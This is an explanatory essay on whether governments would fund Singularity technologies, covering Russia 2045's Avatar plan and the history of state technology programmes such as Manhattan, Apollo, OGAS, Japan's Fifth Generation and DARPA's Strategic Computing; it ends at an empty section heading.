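# Would governments fund Singularity technologies in the national interest, and would it change which countries lead?

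## What did people in 2012 think a state might do about the Singularity?

The Global Future 2045 Congress met in Moscow in February 2012 to discuss how technology might remake human life by mid-century. In an article about the congress the following month, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that he thought Russia's rulers were unusually open to talk of a technological Singularity. If they decided that heavy spending on very advanced technology was in the national interest, he thought, Russia might join the United States, Europe and Japan as a major actor in the field. He saw no clear evidence that they had decided this.

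The Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technology changes too fast to predict. The usual reasoning is that a machine better than people at designing machines could design its own successor, which could do the same again, so past rates of progress would no longer be a guide to future ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to popularise the idea. *Salvation, through avatars* (Segal, 2013) summarised his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* as arguing that technology advances exponentially and will end by erasing the difference between human and machine. Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, by which time, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, people will be able to multiply their intelligence many millions of times. MIT Technology Review (2013) noted that people often call the idea a nerd religion.

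The 2012 discussion covered five Singularity-relevant technologies: advanced AI, robotics, brain-computer interfaces (devices that turn brain signals into commands for a machine), brain emulation (a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave like it) and life extension. All five also have ordinary uses. Factories buy robots to weld car bodies, and by 2013 Segal could cite brain implants that let paralysed people move robotic arms. A government can therefore spend heavily on any of these fields without considering the Singularity, so a robotics budget alone is not evidence that ministers believe in it.

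### Russia 2045 and the Avatar plan

Dmitry Itskov, a 31-year-old Russian who had made his fortune in internet media, organised the congress. He founded a movement called Russia 2045 in February 2011 and later gave it an international name, the 2045 Initiative. The Initiative says Russian specialists in neural interfaces, robotics and artificial organs took part from the start. According to a description reproduced in *2045* (Danaylov, 2012), the organisers counted more than 50 leading scientists at the Moscow congress and wanted them to form the core of a worldwide research network. The network's ultimate goal was to move a person's consciousness into an artificial body.

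Itskov called the main project Avatar and divided it into four stages. In *How would you like to invest in immortality?* (Dillow, 2013), he gave much the same dates that Danaylov found in the movement's video manifesto.

| Stage | What it would achieve | Target date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar A | A robot copy of the human body, under a person's control through a brain-computer interface | 2020 | Missed |
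| Avatar B | An artificial body with life support for a human brain, which surgeons would transplant at the end of life | 2025 | Missed |
| Avatar C | An artificial brain that can take over a person's memories and personality | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Avatar D | A body resembling a hologram | 2045 | Not yet due |

In Avatar A the operator stays in an ordinary body and acts at a distance. Avatar B keeps the biological brain and discards the rest of the body, which Itskov thought could add 200 to 300 years of life. Avatar C discards the brain too. It depends on ReBrain, a project to work out how the brain functions and build a working equivalent, which the manifesto placed between 2030 and 2035. Reported dates varied. Fight Aging!'s *More Background on the Russia 2045 Initiative*, in March 2012, quoted a Wired passage saying that Itskov hoped within ten years to have a robot that could store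 a human mind, more than a decade ahead of his own plan.

The supporters' best argument came from Martine Rothblatt, founder of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, who told Segal that the plan was "no more wild" than liver and kidney transplants had seemed in the early 1960s. The comparison fits Avatar B reasonably well, since that stage is an extreme transplant. It fits Avatar C much less well, because copying a mind into a machine requires knowing which features of the brain make up the mind, whereas a surgeon can move a kidney without knowing how to build one. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who spoke at Itskov's second congress, complained that the plan left many dots unconnected and was not a real road map.

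Fight Aging!, a life-extension blog that favours repairing the biological body, thought Itskov had exchanged one set of hard problems for another: connecting the brain to a machine, keeping the brain alive outside the body, and dealing with the brain's ageing in the meantime. The blog considered it an open question whether these problems are easier. Its post *An Interview With Dmitry Itskov of Russia 2045* also objected that if a machine copies a mind and the original then dies, the procedure is "an expensive form of suicide" that leaves a copy behind. Replacing neurons one at a time, so that the person never stops existing, might avoid this, but the blog thought such technology was a long way off.

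### Interest without support

Goertzel's article gave conflicting accounts of the Russian state's attitude to Singularity-related goals. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on brain emulation, had found Russian officials more willing than American or European officials to discuss them. Danila Medvedev, a Russian futurist and a founder of the cryonics company KrioRus, said there was "no actual support whatsoever".

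Koene and Medvedev could both be right, because Koene was describing conversations and Medvedev was describing support. An official can enjoy talking about immortality without committing to anything. Koene and Goertzel were also not detached observers. Singularity Weblog, Danaylov's site, lists both among the speakers at Itskov's congresses, and foreign guests at such events tend to meet the officials who are already curious. Medvedev worked in Russia, so he was better placed to notice whether official interest led to support.

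Itskov's dealings with the government mostly support what Medvedev said. In May 2011 the American actor Steven Seagal wrote an open letter asking Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, to back Russia 2045. PR Newswire's *Steven Seagal Asks For Russian PM Vladimir Putin's Support in Immortality Research* (2011), a release from the movement, gave its aim as making Russia the centre of research on immortality and artificial bodies. The movement then sent Putin its own letter requesting support for an international research centre. Itskov (2011) said the response was a panel discussion at the Ministry of Education and Science and a protocol (in Russian official usage, the minutes of a meeting) in favour of several of the movement's initiatives. He did not mention any funding.

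He made that statement to correct the New York Times, which had printed a photograph of a poster showing Putin's face and the words "Immortality 2045". Itskov called the suggestion that Putin had taken a personal interest "patently false". He also argued that taking part was "strategically important for our country", but he was speaking as a petitioner, and no minister is on record as adopting this view.

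By April 2013 Itskov had made no further progress. Rubleva (2013), in *I, Robot*, reported that the movement's manifesto gave Russia the leading role and that Russian officials had been slow to respond. "I managed to speak to some of them, but it was inconclusive," Itskov told her. He was looking for investors and had reason to exaggerate his official backing, so this admission is more credible than a claim of support would have been. Lack of access probably doesn't explain the slow response, because his business partner, Konstantin Rykov, had sat in the State Duma for the ruling party.

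### The conjecture in four steps

For Goertzel's conjecture to come true, four things have to happen in order:

1. Rulers and senior officials take the idea of the Singularity seriously, whether or not they fund anything. This is elite interest.
2. They judge that pursuing the relevant technologies is a national interest.
3. They pay heavily for it.
4. The technological balance shifts, meaning that leadership in the most consequential technologies is divided among countries differently from before.

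Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeds. If each had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four happening would be one in sixteen. The Russian evidence from 2012 covers only elite interest.

The later steps are also difficult. To judge something a national interest, a government needs a reason that matters to it, such as security, prestige or growth. Itskov offered one when he compared his project with the American space programme, which, Dillow reported, he saw as a driver of technological and economic development. "Heavily" has no fixed meaning, but other governments' spending gives a sense of scale. Rubleva contrasted Russian indifference with the European Union, which had reportedly just committed a billion euros to a computer model of the human brain. The technological balance is relative, so a country that doubles its spending while its rivals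 triple theirs loses ground. The choice of rivals therefore matters too, and the 2012 comparison left out China.

A state might also spend heavily on AI for reasons unrelated to the Singularity, perhaps because its generals want better drones or its finance ministry wants higher productivity. That spending could still shift the balance of power between countries, but the cause would not be openness to the Singularity, the trait Goertzel singled out in Russia's rulers.

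### What became of the movement

Having got little from the state, Itskov turned to private wealth. In the summer of 2012 he wrote to everyone on the Forbes list of billionaires, 1,266 people by the count in Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012), and urged them to fund research into immortality. IEEE Spectrum's *Do Billionaires Crave Eternal Life* pointed out that their average age was about 66, so the offer of a brain transplant in a dozen years was well timed for them. Itskov told Rubleva that nobody had answered publicly, though he claimed some interest in private. By March 2013 he was planning a company that would reinvest all its profits for ten years before paying any out, and whose early investors would be first in line for artificial bodies. He told reporters that his earlier hope of doing everything on a non-profit basis had been "naive thinking".

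The second congress took place in New York in June 2013. Kurzweil and Church were among the speakers, and more than 230 journalists attended. The main attraction was to be a robotic copy of Itskov's head, which the roboticist David Hanson was building with 36 motors so that Itskov could move its face and speak through it from another room. The head arrived late, and Itskov, apparently unhappy with its realism, kept it backstage. The following year, the Center for Genetics and Society's *How Long Is Immortality?* reported that the website gave a claimed membership of 33,816 and no sign of a third congress.

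In *Sociocultural aspects of discussions about a cybernetic substratum*, published in a Vladivostok university journal in 2017, Itskov was still defending Russia 2045. He attributed hostility to the project largely to inertia in people's worldviews and to their ignorance of older traditions with similar ideas, such as Russian cosmism and Buddhism. He thought critics objected to the idea more than they doubted its feasibility. The article describes no working device, although Avatar A was due three years later.

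The movement met the manifesto's easiest goals, taking an international name and building an online network. The manifesto also forecast new centres for cybernetic life extension in 2013 and 2014. Google and the geneticist Craig Venter did start life-extension ventures around then, but theirs was biological research. The manifesto promised thought-controlled avatars as popular as cars by 2020, and nothing of the kind exists. It also forecast that several projects would be "in testing mode" that year, including android servants for the home and flying cars. The forecast about flying cars was roughly right, though Itskov did not contribute to their development. The goal for 2025 was to move a human brain into a machine, which no one has done.

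### Announced, budgeted and spent money

Itskov's finances also show why a single figure for a programme can mislead. The amount promised in an announcement, the amount allotted in a budget law and the amount actually spent can differ widely. Announcements tend to cover many years and count older programmes again, and they often include private contributions that nobody has yet secured. Legislatures also revise budgets, and agencies fail to spend all they receive.

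Itskov planned to raise several hundred million dollars, according to MIT Technology Review, but he had spent far less. Shortly before the New York congress, he told Segal that he had put in $3 million of his own money. MIT Technology Review reported that the congress alone cost $3 million. If these are separate sums, he had spent about $6 million. If they overlap, the congress used nearly all the money and left little for the 30 researchers he claimed to be paying in Russia. No government is known to have budgeted anything for him.

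Reports on state programmes also blur the line between money promised, allotted and paid out. In June 2013, MIT Technology Review described the American BRAIN Initiative, a brain-mapping programme, as "funded with $100 million", when President Obama had only proposed that sum for the next year's budget. Russia later turned to longevity research, and *Stopping the clock* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) recounts that Putin announced a national project on health-preserving technologies in 2024. *Crioterapie, porci „pitici” și organe imprimate 3D*, by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, draws on the Wall Street Journal and puts the longevity initiative at $26 billion, which could be any of the three.

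## What makes a government pay for a radical technology?

Companies usually pay for new products because they expect to sell them. A radical technology is harder to finance this way because it may take decades to work or never work at all, and if it succeeds, other firms will share the gains without having paid for them. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) is the classic account of why such risks and shared gains lead a market economy to spend too little on research. A third reason is that knowledge costs the same to produce however many factories use it. Society gains most when everyone can use it cheaply, but then the inventor earns little.

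Suppose a project costs $100 million and would bring the economy $300 million in benefits, but the company paying for it could collect only $80 million. The company will refuse, although the country would gain $200 million overall. A government can pay, because it can recover the cost by taxing everyone who benefits. Arrow expected this underinvestment to be worst in basic research. Tassey's *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* (2005) lists complexity, timing and economies of scale among the causes, along with benefits that spill over to others.

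The public-goods argument for state funding can justify spending on cancer drugs, fusion power or brain emulation, so it does not explain why a government pays for one of them and not the others.

### Why national security is the usual ground

A defence ministry has less trouble than a company justifying spending on a radical technology, because it buys for its own use and so need not capture the wider gains. It can also accept a price that civilian customers would refuse, and it wins support from legislators more easily. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan found that American programmes to support commercial technology had struggled since the mid-1960s, except in agriculture and health. A 1965 scheme that helped universities advise small businesses lost its funding during the Vietnam War. A later programme of joint research with companies barely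 survived attacks in Congress after the 1994 elections.

Robbins (2018), in *Innovation Policy and "Creative Insecurity"*, drew on the political scientist Linda Weiss to explain why US support for innovation is concentrated in defence and security departments. Americans tend to distrust state intervention in the economy but largely exempt the military. International trade rules also exempt military procurement, which protects subsidies that other countries could otherwise challenge.

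The national security label is therefore useful even for projects with large civilian benefits. In 2022 the US Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which supports the semiconductor industry. Flynn, Levy and colleagues (2025) quote the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, calling it "foremost a national security initiative" because Taiwan, which China might invade, made more than 90% of the most advanced chips.

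### Ruttan: the military as first customer

Based on six cases, Ruttan argued that military research and purchasing lay behind many of America's general-purpose technologies, which change production across many industries.

| Technology | What the military or a defence agency paid for |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | An Air Force order for refuelling tankers solved the problem of financing the Boeing 707 |
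| Nuclear power | The Navy's submarine reactor led directly to the design of an early power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania |
| Computers | The Army funded ENIAC, completed in 1946, and an Air Force air-defence project pushed IBM towards transistors |
| Semiconductors | The Army Signal Corps was funding about half of Bell Laboratories' transistor development by 1953 |
| Internet | The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, started the network that became the internet |
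| Space | The Army built rockets, and the Air Force and CIA built spy satellites |

Government purchases mattered as much as research. Manufacturers make a device better and more cheaply as they produce more of it, but they need customers for the early, expensive versions. Defence orders still made up almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960, and they sustained the industry until civilian buyers could afford its products.

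Ruttan's history does not establish that these technologies needed the military. Bell Laboratories, a private company's research arm, invented the transistor, and Ruttan himself noted that private firms had developed electric power without the state. Several of his six technologies might still have arrived without defence money, but later. The 2007 *Review article* on his book called its research "too casual to support the conclusions drawn" and noted that it covered only the United States after the Second World War. Military backing did not guarantee commercial success either, since the American nuclear industry stopped expanding in the late 1970s.

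Biotechnology is his main exception. From the late 1930s, private foundations and civilian agencies paid for more than three decades of the underlying research, mostly in university and government laboratories. When defence agencies became interested in biological weapons, they had to go to those laboratories for expertise. So a government can pay for a radical technology for health reasons, which is especially relevant to life extension.

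### Taylor: threats abroad against quarrels at home

Ruttan's cases show what one threatened superpower did. The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor proposes a theory, which he calls creative insecurity, to explain why some countries innovate more than others.

New technology creates losers as well as winners. In an interview excerpt published by Georgia Tech, Taylor said that the losers "resort to politics to slow innovation". A government preoccupied with domestic conflict tends to give in to them. A foreign threat gives it a reason to resist them, because it then needs weapons made at home, or exports that earn the foreign currency to buy strategic goods. According to the abstract of his book *The Politics of Innovation*, the balance between domestic rivalries and external threats ultimately drives a country's competitiveness in science and technology.

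Before testing the theory, Taylor (2018) tried to rule out the usual alternative, that good institutions produce innovation. *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* lists 20 countries, from Botswana and India to Norway and Australia, that had been strong democracies for at least 30 years without becoming top innovators. He concluded that good domestic institutions are neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation.

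He measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cite often. He then scored 34 countries on a scale from 1, where domestic tensions dominate, to 5, where external threats do. Strikes, inequality and a recent civil war lower a country's score. A long recent history of foreign conflict and heavy imports of food and energy raise it. He plotted these scores against innovation rates from 1970 to 2010. In a separate comparison for 1975 to 1995, he ranked conflict from no military action, through threats and displays of force, to war. He found that higher levels of threat went with higher rates of innovation.

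The scale is flawed because a country that imports its oil scores as more threatened even if nobody menaces it, and because strikes or inequality might slow innovation for reasons unrelated to foreign policy. *Innovation and Threats* (2020) avoids these problems by measuring threat with an index of the population, economic and military strength of the states that held unfriendly foreign-policy positions towards each country. Regressions using this measure still linked greater threat to more innovation, including at the frontier of defence technology.

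A correlation between external threat and innovation does not show which causes the other, and Robbins thought Taylor might have reversed cause and effect for the United States. The country is geographically remote and has the world's strongest military, yet by Taylor's count it took part in more than 150 militarised disputes between 1970 and 2012. Robbins suggested that well-run, inventive countries become powerful and then seek out conflict. He also named Turkey as a country with serious external threats, reasonable internal cohesion and little innovation. Robbins was a doctoral student writing in a student journal, but Turkey is a fair objection to any claim that threat is enough to produce innovation.

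Patents also measure what a whole country produces, whereas Goertzel's conjecture concerns what a government decides to fund. Aum and Wang (2024), in *Insecurity and Ambition*, studied government decisions more directly by examining China's innovation policies and research spending. According to Georgia Tech's *What Drives China's Innovation Efforts in the Science and Technology Fields?*, they found that China increased its efforts when external threats outweighed internal ones, as Taylor's theory predicts, but also when external threats receded. They proposed a second motive, "creative ambition", in which a state innovates to gain influence.

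### How officials come to see a threat

A threat affects a government's spending on a technology only if officials perceive the threat and connect it with that technology. *Innovation and Threats* cites a study by Schmid and Huang of why Japan adopted railways when China did not. They attributed the difference to how each country understood the link between railways and its international security.

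Political scientists use the term securitisation for the process by which an issue becomes a security matter. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that someone with authority usually argues that the survival of something valued, typically the nation, is in danger and asks for exceptional measures, and an audience accepts or rejects the case. According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), acceptance is more likely when the technology is close to being militarily useful, when security agencies control access to information about it, and when the public already sees another country as a rival. People who use a technology every day are harder to frighten, because they can compare the warning with their own experience.

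Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts on AI and found that national security bodies tended to write about threats from an adversary, while civilian departments tended to write about risks that need managing. In a 2019 report by a national security commission on AI, 10.67% of the coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.34% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The sample is small, and the coding measured language rather than spending. But the distinction matters because an official who sees an adversary has a reason to build the technology faster, while one who sees a risk may only want rules for it.

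The people who raise the alarm can also benefit from it. Sapolsky and Gholz (2021), in *The defense innovation machine*, consider American warnings of falling behind China too alarmist and attribute them to a thriving system for assessing threats. Companies also make national security arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon telling the US government that "technological dynamism and open markets" best serve national security. In China, by contrast, Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, found that the central government itself used security language about AI to mobilise local governments, companies and the public.

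*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how a technology that does not yet exist can attract money for years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined future date. Nobody can check that promise now, so investors can go on believing it, whereas ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. Talk of an AGI arms race adds urgency, because waiting for proof might mean losing to a rival.

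Belsunces Gonçalves analysed statements by AI leaders but did not test whether they changed any official's mind. He also treated AGI as technically infeasible, which is much harder to defend after the progress of 2026. His account of the rhetoric holds even if AGI is feasible, because a promise that can't be checked when it is made may still come true. Itskov's plan was easier to check because he had given it dates.

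### Five conditions

No author cited here proposes the following list, but it combines their findings. A government is most likely to pay heavily for a radical technology when five conditions hold:

1. **Threat.** Officials feel threatened from abroad and think the technology bears on the threat.
2. **Belief.** Rulers think the technology would matter if it worked.
3. **Expertise.** Credible specialists can say that it is feasible and what to do next.
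4. **Means.** The country has the money, people and industry to build it.
5. **No private funder.** Companies are not already paying for it.

These conditions are not strict requirements. In biotechnology, for example, a concern for health can replace a foreign threat. But when one condition is missing, the result is usually a smaller programme or none, even if the others hold.

Without a threat, a promising project competes with schools and pensions for money, and it easily loses, as the American programmes for commercial technology show. Without a belief that the technology would help, a threatened government spends its money on something else. China, for example, did not connect its insecurity with railways. Without expertise, an enthusiastic ruler has nothing specific to fund. George Church complained that Itskov had no road map, and a finance ministry would have had even more reason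 to complain.

A government may want a technology but lack the means to develop it. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, argued that external danger gives states a reason to copy or outdo the leading powers, but that states differ in their ability to extract the resources to do so from their own societies. Money is not always enough either. Ruttan attributed America's early post-war capacity in rockets and satellites almost entirely to Wernher von Braun's German team, whose scientists and surviving rockets the US Army had acquired. A country without such people has to train or attract them, which can take longer than passing a budget.

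AI most clearly fails the condition that no private funder is available. In 2006, Ruttan doubted that private firms would supply the next general-purpose technologies without substantial public support. The state did support AI research from the early 1960s, but companies now pay most of the cost of the leading systems. Belsunces Gonçalves cites a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in April 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts the state's small role in developing AI with its role in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications.

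When companies will build a technology anyway, the state has less reason to build it and can buy, subsidise or regulate it instead. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a fully state-run American AI project is very unlikely because of its cost, legal obstacles and the government's lack of capacity, and the companies would probably oppose it. A government may still pay when companies are working in the wrong place or on the wrong thing. Chip-making was already profitable when Congress passed the CHIPS Act, but too much of it was in Taiwan.

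Elite interest, which Koene noticed among Russian officials, meets at most the condition of belief. It does not create a threat, a feasible plan or an industry.

### Prestige, patronage and the ruler's own health

The list is based on what rulers think the country needs, but they also pay for technology to impress people, to reward friends and, in the case of medicine, to live longer. An ageing president's enthusiasm for life extension is therefore weak evidence of a national strategy.

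A government's stated reason for funding a technology is a poor guide to why it is paying, because calling a project a security matter brings political support and legal protection whatever the real motive. Budgets and contracts are better evidence. The following table lists what one would expect to see under each motive.

| Motive | When spending rises | What the money buys | After the ruler leaves |
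|---|---|---|---|
| Security | When a rival gains ground | Equipment that its users test and then order in quantity | A successor who faces the same rival keeps paying |
| Ambition abroad | Even when threats recede | Positions in new fields where no country leads yet | Spending continues if the ambition is widely shared |
| Prestige | Before anniversaries, summits and elections | One visible achievement with little follow-up | The successor drops or renames the project |
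| Patronage | When allies need rewarding | Contracts for friends and relatives, with few checks on results | The money moves to the successor's allies |
| Personal health | As the ruler ages | Treatments for old age, with the elite first in line | Interest fades unless the public benefits too |

Governments fund programmes for a mix of these motives. Prestige can serve the national interest, since a spectacular success may discourage an enemy or attract foreign scientists. Favouritism can too, if a relative of the president runs the best laboratory. A single year's budget will rarely show which motive led to the funding.

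How a government responds to failure reveals more about why it is paying. A ministry that needs a working device will cancel a contract or find another supplier, while a patron who wants to enrich a supplier has reason to keep paying. The American military went further with semiconductors. Under its policy of "second sourcing", it wanted more than one company able to make the same component, which Ruttan credits with spreading knowledge and bringing new firms into the industry. A patron of a single supplier would have had good reason to avoid that policy.

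## What came of earlier state programmes of this kind?

### Two bombs and a Moon landing

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon, are the state programmes people most often cite as models. Both met all five conditions for heavy state funding.

In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to develop nuclear weapons before Germany did. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, credits the letter with launching the Manhattan Project, but the government at first spent only $6,000. Roosevelt committed himself only after a British committee concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible and Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American wartime research, brought him the findings. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), he gave final approval in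 December 1942. Earlier that month, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

By then, physicists understood how a bomb would release its energy, but nobody knew the best way to make enough uranium-235 or plutonium to fill one, so the army built plants for several methods at once. In 1944 the laboratory at Los Alamos found that its planned plutonium bomb would not work and switched to a different design. The project could survive mistakes like this because it had the money to pursue alternatives.

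Germany, the rival that had justified the project, surrendered in May 1945. The army tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Many of the scientists opposed using the weapon on Japan, but the project's leaders sped up the work anyway (Klare, 2025).

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly $34 billion today. In its peak year the project took 1% of federal spending and about 0.4% of GDP.

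Apollo's goal of a Moon landing followed two American humiliations in April 1961. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed. President Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space contest the United States could win. Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing because it needed a far bigger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets would count for less. In May, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing by the end of the decade. NASA, the civilian space agency, achieved it in July 1969.

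Estimates of Apollo's cost differ by a factor of about two even after adjusting for inflation. The Congressional Research Service gives $98 billion in 2008 dollars, which is about $150 billion now. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, estimated $288 billion in 2019 dollars by including the preparatory Gemini flights and robotic missions and using NASA's own price index. His later spreadsheet for the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, raises the total to $326 billion in 2024 dollars. He calculated that the country would have needed to spend $702 billion to match the share of the economy it spent in the 1960s. Apollo's share of federal spending peaked at 2.2%, and NASA's total share reached 4.4% in 1966.

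The US government stopped funding Apollo after six Moon landings. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* quotes the reason NASA gave in its 1973 budget proposal, that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished". Spending for prestige tends to end once the goal is met. According to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, the current American lunar programme will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028, compared with $290 billion for Apollo up to its first landing, both in roughly today's money.

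The Soviet atomic bomb project began much like the American one. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies were also sending home British findings. Stalin approved a small project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and two weeks after Hiroshima he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a much larger one.

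No one has a reliable figure for the cost of the Soviet atomic bomb programme, because the state set prices and prisoners did much of the construction. A 1950 CIA estimate put the workforce at between 330,000 and 460,000 people, many of them in uranium mines. Stalin knew from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described the American plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which closely followed the American design, in August 1949.

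### A network for the planned economy

The Soviet state never gave comparable backing to a national computer network. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* traces the idea to *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, a 1961 collection of papers timed for that year's Communist Party congress. The following year Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who headed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in a project he called the All-State Automated System, or OGAS.

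Glushkov wanted to connect a main computer centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners would receive production figures quickly and could use computer models to work out how much of each product the country needed. The state would still set the plan. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, he also considered electronic money.

ARPANET, the American network that became the internet, started up in 1969, and Glushkov could point to it as a rival. He later recalled that his own network would have cost about 20 billion roubles over the first 15 years, or less than 1% of the state budget each year. He expected it to return 100 billion.

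The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, considered Glushkov's plan on 1 October 1970. According to the New East Digital Archive, General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev and Premier Aleksei Kosygin had promised to back it, but neither attended the meeting. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued against the network, which threatened to strengthen a rival agency, and the Politburo approved only separate computer systems for individual ministries and enterprises.

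Historians mostly blame institutions for the failure of Soviet plans to build a national computer network. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces how Soviet agencies debated and revised the proposals through the 1960s and 1970s. The MIT Press Bookstore summary of Benjamin Peters's history of one such plan, OGAS, attributes its failure to unregulated competition among self-interested bureaucracies, whereas ARPANET had state subsidies and cooperative researchers. The Times Higher Education review of the same book, *How Not to Network a Nation*, puts more weight on the design, which was rigid and centrally directed, while ARPANET could route messages around a failure. Even a better design would have required the ministries to share data that each had an incentive to hoard.

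OGAS bears directly on Goertzel's conjecture because the Soviet finance minister stopped it even though the country's two most powerful men had taken the idea seriously enough to promise support.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

Japanese companies had built their computer industry largely on machines compatible with those of IBM, the American market leader. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a plan to leap ahead with a new kind of machine. A committee under Tohru Moto-oka, a professor at the University of Tokyo, had drawn up the plan, and the engineer Kazuhiro Fuchi ran ICOT, the institute that carried it out.

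Fuchi chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer derives answers from them. A computer can make many of these inferences at once, so ICOT expected a machine with many processors, built for logic, to reason very quickly. MITI hoped such computers would translate languages, understand speech and answer questions as an expert would.

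Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project ran from 1982 to 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, then $417 million, and its staff at about 100 young engineers. The average yearly cost was about 0.01% of the Japanese government's annual budget, too little to explain the alarm the project caused abroad. Britain started the Alvey Programme for computing research in 1983, with £200 million of public money and £150 million from industry. The European Community launched ESPRIT the following year. In the United States, companies formed a joint research venture, and the Pentagon started Strategic Computing.

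The project produced working machines, the largest of which linked 512 processors, but they had few buyers. ICOT had designed its hardware for logic programming, while manufacturers of general-purpose chips were selling millions and could afford to release a faster model every year or two. By the time a specialised machine was ready, an ordinary workstation could run logic programs well enough, along with other software. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the result a disastrous failure and says that the market was not interested in the software even when it was free.

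Foreign researchers who assessed Japan's Fifth Generation project in 1992 were kinder. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the use of logic as a single framework for hardware and software, and the gains in speed from parallel processing. Tick (1992), a former ICOT visitor, gave an "insider's view" in *ICOT Evaluation Report*. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the plan, because MITI had gathered the best available advice, built a consensus and passed the results to industry. These reviewers worked in the same field and were judging the research. The project had also promised Japan a lead in computing, which it did not deliver.

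Strategic Computing was a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, by then renamed DARPA. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), it came about because, at the same time, computer scientists thought chips, computer designs and AI were all ready for rapid progress, President Reagan was raising military spending, Congress feared Japan, and two capable DARPA officials wanted the same money for different reasons.

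The officials were Robert Cooper, the agency's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office. Kahn pictured a pyramid with chip-making at the bottom, then new computer designs, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. He wanted to fund promising research at each level and see what it made possible. Cooper did not think he could sell that in Washington, so he built the pitch around three military systems that non-technical politicians could understand, as the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists one for each service: robotic vehicles for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and battle management software for the Navy.

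DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, or $2.5 billion to $3 billion in today's money. This was about 0.01% of federal spending at the time. Roland and Shiman counted at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Kahn and Cooper had both left by the end of 1985, and budget cuts over the next two years fell heavily on the programme because Reagan had protected his missile defence plan.

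DARPA cancelled the robotic vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The two technologies that had looked most promising, computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), were the greatest disappointments. But speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their targets, the Navy got two useful planning systems, and new computers that split a task among many processors reached the market. A program for scheduling military transport reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI during the decade.

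Roland and Shiman blame the plan's structure. An Apollo spacecraft had more than seven million parts, but engineers already had those parts or could see how to make them, so the problem was to fit them together. Strategic Computing scheduled the use of components that nobody had invented. When expert systems stalled, everything above them in Kahn's pyramid stalled too. Roland and Shiman conclude that no rational plan could have connected such components in advance.

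The planners also could not tell which research would matter. Connectionism, an approach that models computers on the links between brain cells, had some influence on the programme in the late 1980s but faded before the programme ended. Neural networks, which grew from that approach, are the basis of today's leading AI systems. The programme also left out networking until the late 1980s. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee was meanwhile developing the World Wide Web with almost no financial support. The comparison is a little unfair, since the web ran on an internet that DARPA had paid to start, but leaving out networking still looks like a poor choice. DARPA and MITI were both right that machine intelligence was achievable, but they were wrong about the method and decades too early.

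### Modelling the brain in Europe and America

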